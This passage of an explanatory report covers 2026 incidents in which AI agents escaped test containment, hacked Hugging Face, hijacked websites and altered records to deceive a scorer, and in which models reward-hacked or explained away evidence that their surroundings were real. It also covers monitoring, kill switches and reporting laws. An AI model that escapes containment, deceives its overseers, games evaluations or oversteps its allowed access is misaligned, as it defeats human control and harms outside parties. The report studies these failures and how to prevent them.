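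Anthropic's cases were also rare. The first three it found involved six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. The company had generally checked only a sample of its test records. If a developer checks one record in a hundred, the chance that the sample includes any of six bad runs is about 6 per cent. To have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one, it would have to check about 39 per cent of the records. Automated reviewers now make it practical to check every record.

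The most useful lesson the companies shared was to look for such cases. Anthropic learned it within two days and then urged other developers to look too. OpenAI also shared details of the attack, which Anthropic used to build simulations for testing its own models. But all of this began only after the victim had made the attack public. If Anthropic had found and published its January case in February, OpenAI might have taken the signs in May and June more seriously.

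Anthropic's diagnosis also changed. In July, it considered its cases closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, because the models had been told that everything around them was a simulation. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed both poor operational security and two faults in the models. The models had explained away evidence that the systems were real, and they were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. A locked network would have been almost enough to address the first diagnosis, but the second also requires Anthropic to change how it trains its models.

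### Pauses and faster monitoring

By 25 July, OpenAI had stopped all work with the research model that led the attack. In August, it paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the stricter rules caused significant costs and delays, and that monitoring added an estimated 20 per cent to the computing needed for the monitored work.

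OpenAI also set internal deadlines. It aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of a sign of trouble, and expects them to pause the work if they cannot rule out a likely serious violation within another 30 minutes. According to the company's replay of the July attack, pausing within an hour would have prevented the breach.

The new system had its first serious test on 20 September, when a model in training used a mistake in the network settings to get limited internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began examining the alert three minutes later, Business Today reported. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. It resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

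Containment therefore failed again, in much the same way, about two months after the attack on Hugging Face and despite weeks of security work. Detection was much faster, however. In July, 11 days passed between the agents' first use of the new route and the alert that exposed them to OpenAI. In September, detection took roughly a thousandth of that time. The comparison somewhat overstates the improvement, since the new system's builders knew what sort of event to look for. But the second failure did far less harm because people had acted on the first.

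In November, OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central switch for stopping research work. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that a model must get permission from Control Room before it produces output. Once somebody decides to stop a job, the model can continue for at most 35 seconds. If Control Room breaks down, all the models that depend on it stop. OpenAI put the switch in the system that runs the models because researchers change the code of individual experiments too often for a safeguard there to be reliable.

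OpenAI described the whole arrangement on 18 November. It now trains its most capable models without live internet access, requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage, and regularly has teams of its strongest models try to escape. These escape tests are more promising than the repairs of early July because the models search for routes that nobody has yet found. The company accepts that these requirements slow its releases. But it decides for itself whether the protections are sufficient, and says only that its safety committees "may" review such decisions.

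ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, besides Transluce's pilot, OpenAI has agreed to have METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire, which studies the internals of models, examine its models and safeguards from inside. OpenAI linked this to a voluntary accord it had signed at the White House. METR got eight weeks to investigate Anthropic's incidents, and Anthropic gave it access to records from outside the period when they happened. This was a wider scope than OpenAI had allowed for Hugging Face.

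Anthropic's pauses were shorter or narrower. It stopped outside organisations' hacking tests of its unreleased models, briefly stopped its own hacking tests, and paused the riskier parts of reinforcement learning for several weeks. Organisations that test its models without the usual safeguards must now commit to a list of precautions. They should check that a closed environment is in fact closed, confirm that every task is solvable, tell the model plainly what it may not touch, and watch the test as it runs. Several of these precautions address faults in OpenAI's tests as well as Anthropic's, so the list is an example of one developer learning from another.

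The company had also acted before any of this became public. In February, it discarded three days of training on one model after seeing signs of reward hacking. In April, it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and found faults in more than 10 per cent of those in use. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work. But people sometimes dismissed correct warnings from the automatic checks as false alarms, and the company largely overlooked tests run by other companies, where the summer's failures took place.

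### Reasons to keep going

A developer that pauses loses time, and its competitors may not stop. Anthropic changed its policy for this reason in February 2026. It had earlier pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that it would no longer do so without a significant lead over its competitors. The argument for the change is that if a careful company stops alone, less careful ones will build the most capable models, and the world will be no safer. This is a serious argument, but the new policy makes the promise weakest in a close race, when the temptation to neglect safety is greatest.

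A small example shows why companies that want to be careful may still press on. Suppose a month's pause by one company would prevent 12 units of harm to the world, 3 of which the company itself would bear through repairs, lawsuits and lost trust. If it pauses alone, it loses 5 units because customers go to its rival, so it ends up 2 worse off even though the world gains. If both companies pause, each loses only 1 and ends up at least 2 better off. A court could also make pausing alone worthwhile by making the company bear half the harm its pause would prevent, or 6 units.

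This is roughly why Anthropic called in August for a lawful and verifiable way for the whole industry to slow down together. Amodei has also said Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed it could build AI safely. The company announced its six-week delay although no rival had agreed to match it, so competition doesn't rule out every pause. Eleven days earlier, it had raised $81 billion in the largest share listing on record. New shareholders may make later delays harder, though the money makes them easier to afford.

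OpenAI has another reason to continue, because it regards wide use as part of safety. Chief executive Sam Altman and chief scientist Jakub Pachocki compared AI to cars, which societies made safer with better roads and seat belts instead of banning driving. The comparison fits mistakes that many users encounter and report, but it has little bearing on the cases in this section, most of which arose in training or testing, before the public could learn anything.

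Governments also have financial reasons to hesitate. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that AI attracted $366 billion in venture capital to California in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and that this helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. California still sued OpenAI, alleging that the company had endangered the public.

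### What the law requires companies to report

Apart from the stricter rules that some industries face, three laws deal directly with failures of the most capable models: the European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act, which largely follows SB 53. Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) describes SB 53 as the first law in the United States to regulate developers of such models.

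| | EU AI Act | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What developers must report | Serious incidents | Critical safety incidents | Critical safety incidents |
| To whom | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | California's Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| How fast | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours |
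| Does internal use count? | Doubtful if the model never reaches the market | Yes | Probably, as in California |
| Must developers share lessons with each other? | No | No | No |
| Status in December 2026 | In force since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The law presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training used more than a certain amount of computation. A serious incident is one that leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights. A voluntary code of practice sets specific reporting deadlines, which range from two days for disruption of critical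 infrastructure to 15 for some other harms, with five for serious cybersecurity breaches. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes the company's practices for models that the Act covers, while its older Preparedness Framework does not depend on a computation threshold.

California's definition is narrower in one way and wider in another. It covers loss of control over a model, or theft of its weights, only if this causes death or injury. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage, from one incident. A model that deceives its developer to escape control or monitoring also counts, even if nobody is hurt, provided that the deception makes a catastrophe materially more likely and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it.

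The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so only this last category could clearly apply. The agents altered records to deceive a scorer, but they did so during a test of hacking, not of deception, so a lawyer could argue either side. It is similarly unclear whether the EU rules cover a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The laws are therefore less clear about near misses than about disasters, although the aviation industry found that people can learn the most from near misses, with the least harm.

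The deadlines also cover only the shorter part of the delay, between finding an incident and reporting it. California's 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident, and New York's 72 hours start when it determines that one has occurred. Anthropic told the public about its first three cases within six days of finding them, and OpenAI took a day to disclose the Hugging Face incident. Neither deadline would have shortened the months before that, when nobody had looked. A deadline would matter more for a company that knows about a failure and doesn't disclose it. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German-language wiki and other sites. OpenAI had chosen not to disclose the hijackings before the report.

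Other developers will not automatically see the reports that authorities receive. California's office must publish a yearly summary from 2027, but the summary will combine cases and leave out names, and the individual reports are exempt from the state's public records law. New York's office will also report once a year. Confidentiality encourages companies to be frank and keeps dangerous details from attackers. But a developer could learn about a flaw in a rival's tests a year late, and without enough detail to check its own tests for the same flaw. An office could avoid most of this delay and loss of detail by sending developers a short technical warning within days, as aviation regulators do, without naming anyone.

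California has meanwhile turned to older laws, with its attorney general, Rob Bonta, suing OpenAI on 16 November for unfair competition and creating a public nuisance. He wants a court to order changes, impose penalties and make the company give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). It also pointed to its reports, its stronger safeguards and a new framework for recognising when agents depart from their instructions (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court has yet ruled on the claims.

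OpenAI's reply is partly fair, given what Anthropic, Google and Meta found. But Daniel Kokotajlo told Frenkel and colleagues that the problem was in some sense specific to OpenAI, because its security was very bad and its training careless. The lawsuit relies more on the claim that the company ignored signs that agents would escape than on the fact that they did.

The suit may make developers more careful, since it makes them bear more of the harm, but it may also make them less open. Bonta called the attack one of 80 known incidents, a number that comes from OpenAI's own report to his office that it had lost control of agents during tests more than 80 times. A company that searches its records thoroughly will find more failures, and if each one can be added to a lawsuit, it has a reason to search less. A rule like aviation's immunity for pilots who report their mistakes could protect developers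 that look for failures and disclose them quickly, while leaving them liable for warnings they ignored.

Such a rule would work better if developers also had to search for incidents. Anthropic's search took about two days to find three intrusions that the company had missed, at least one of them for three months or more. If a regulator required developers to search all their test records every month, and outside evaluators checked that they had done so, a case like the one in January could still happen, but the developer would probably find it by March.
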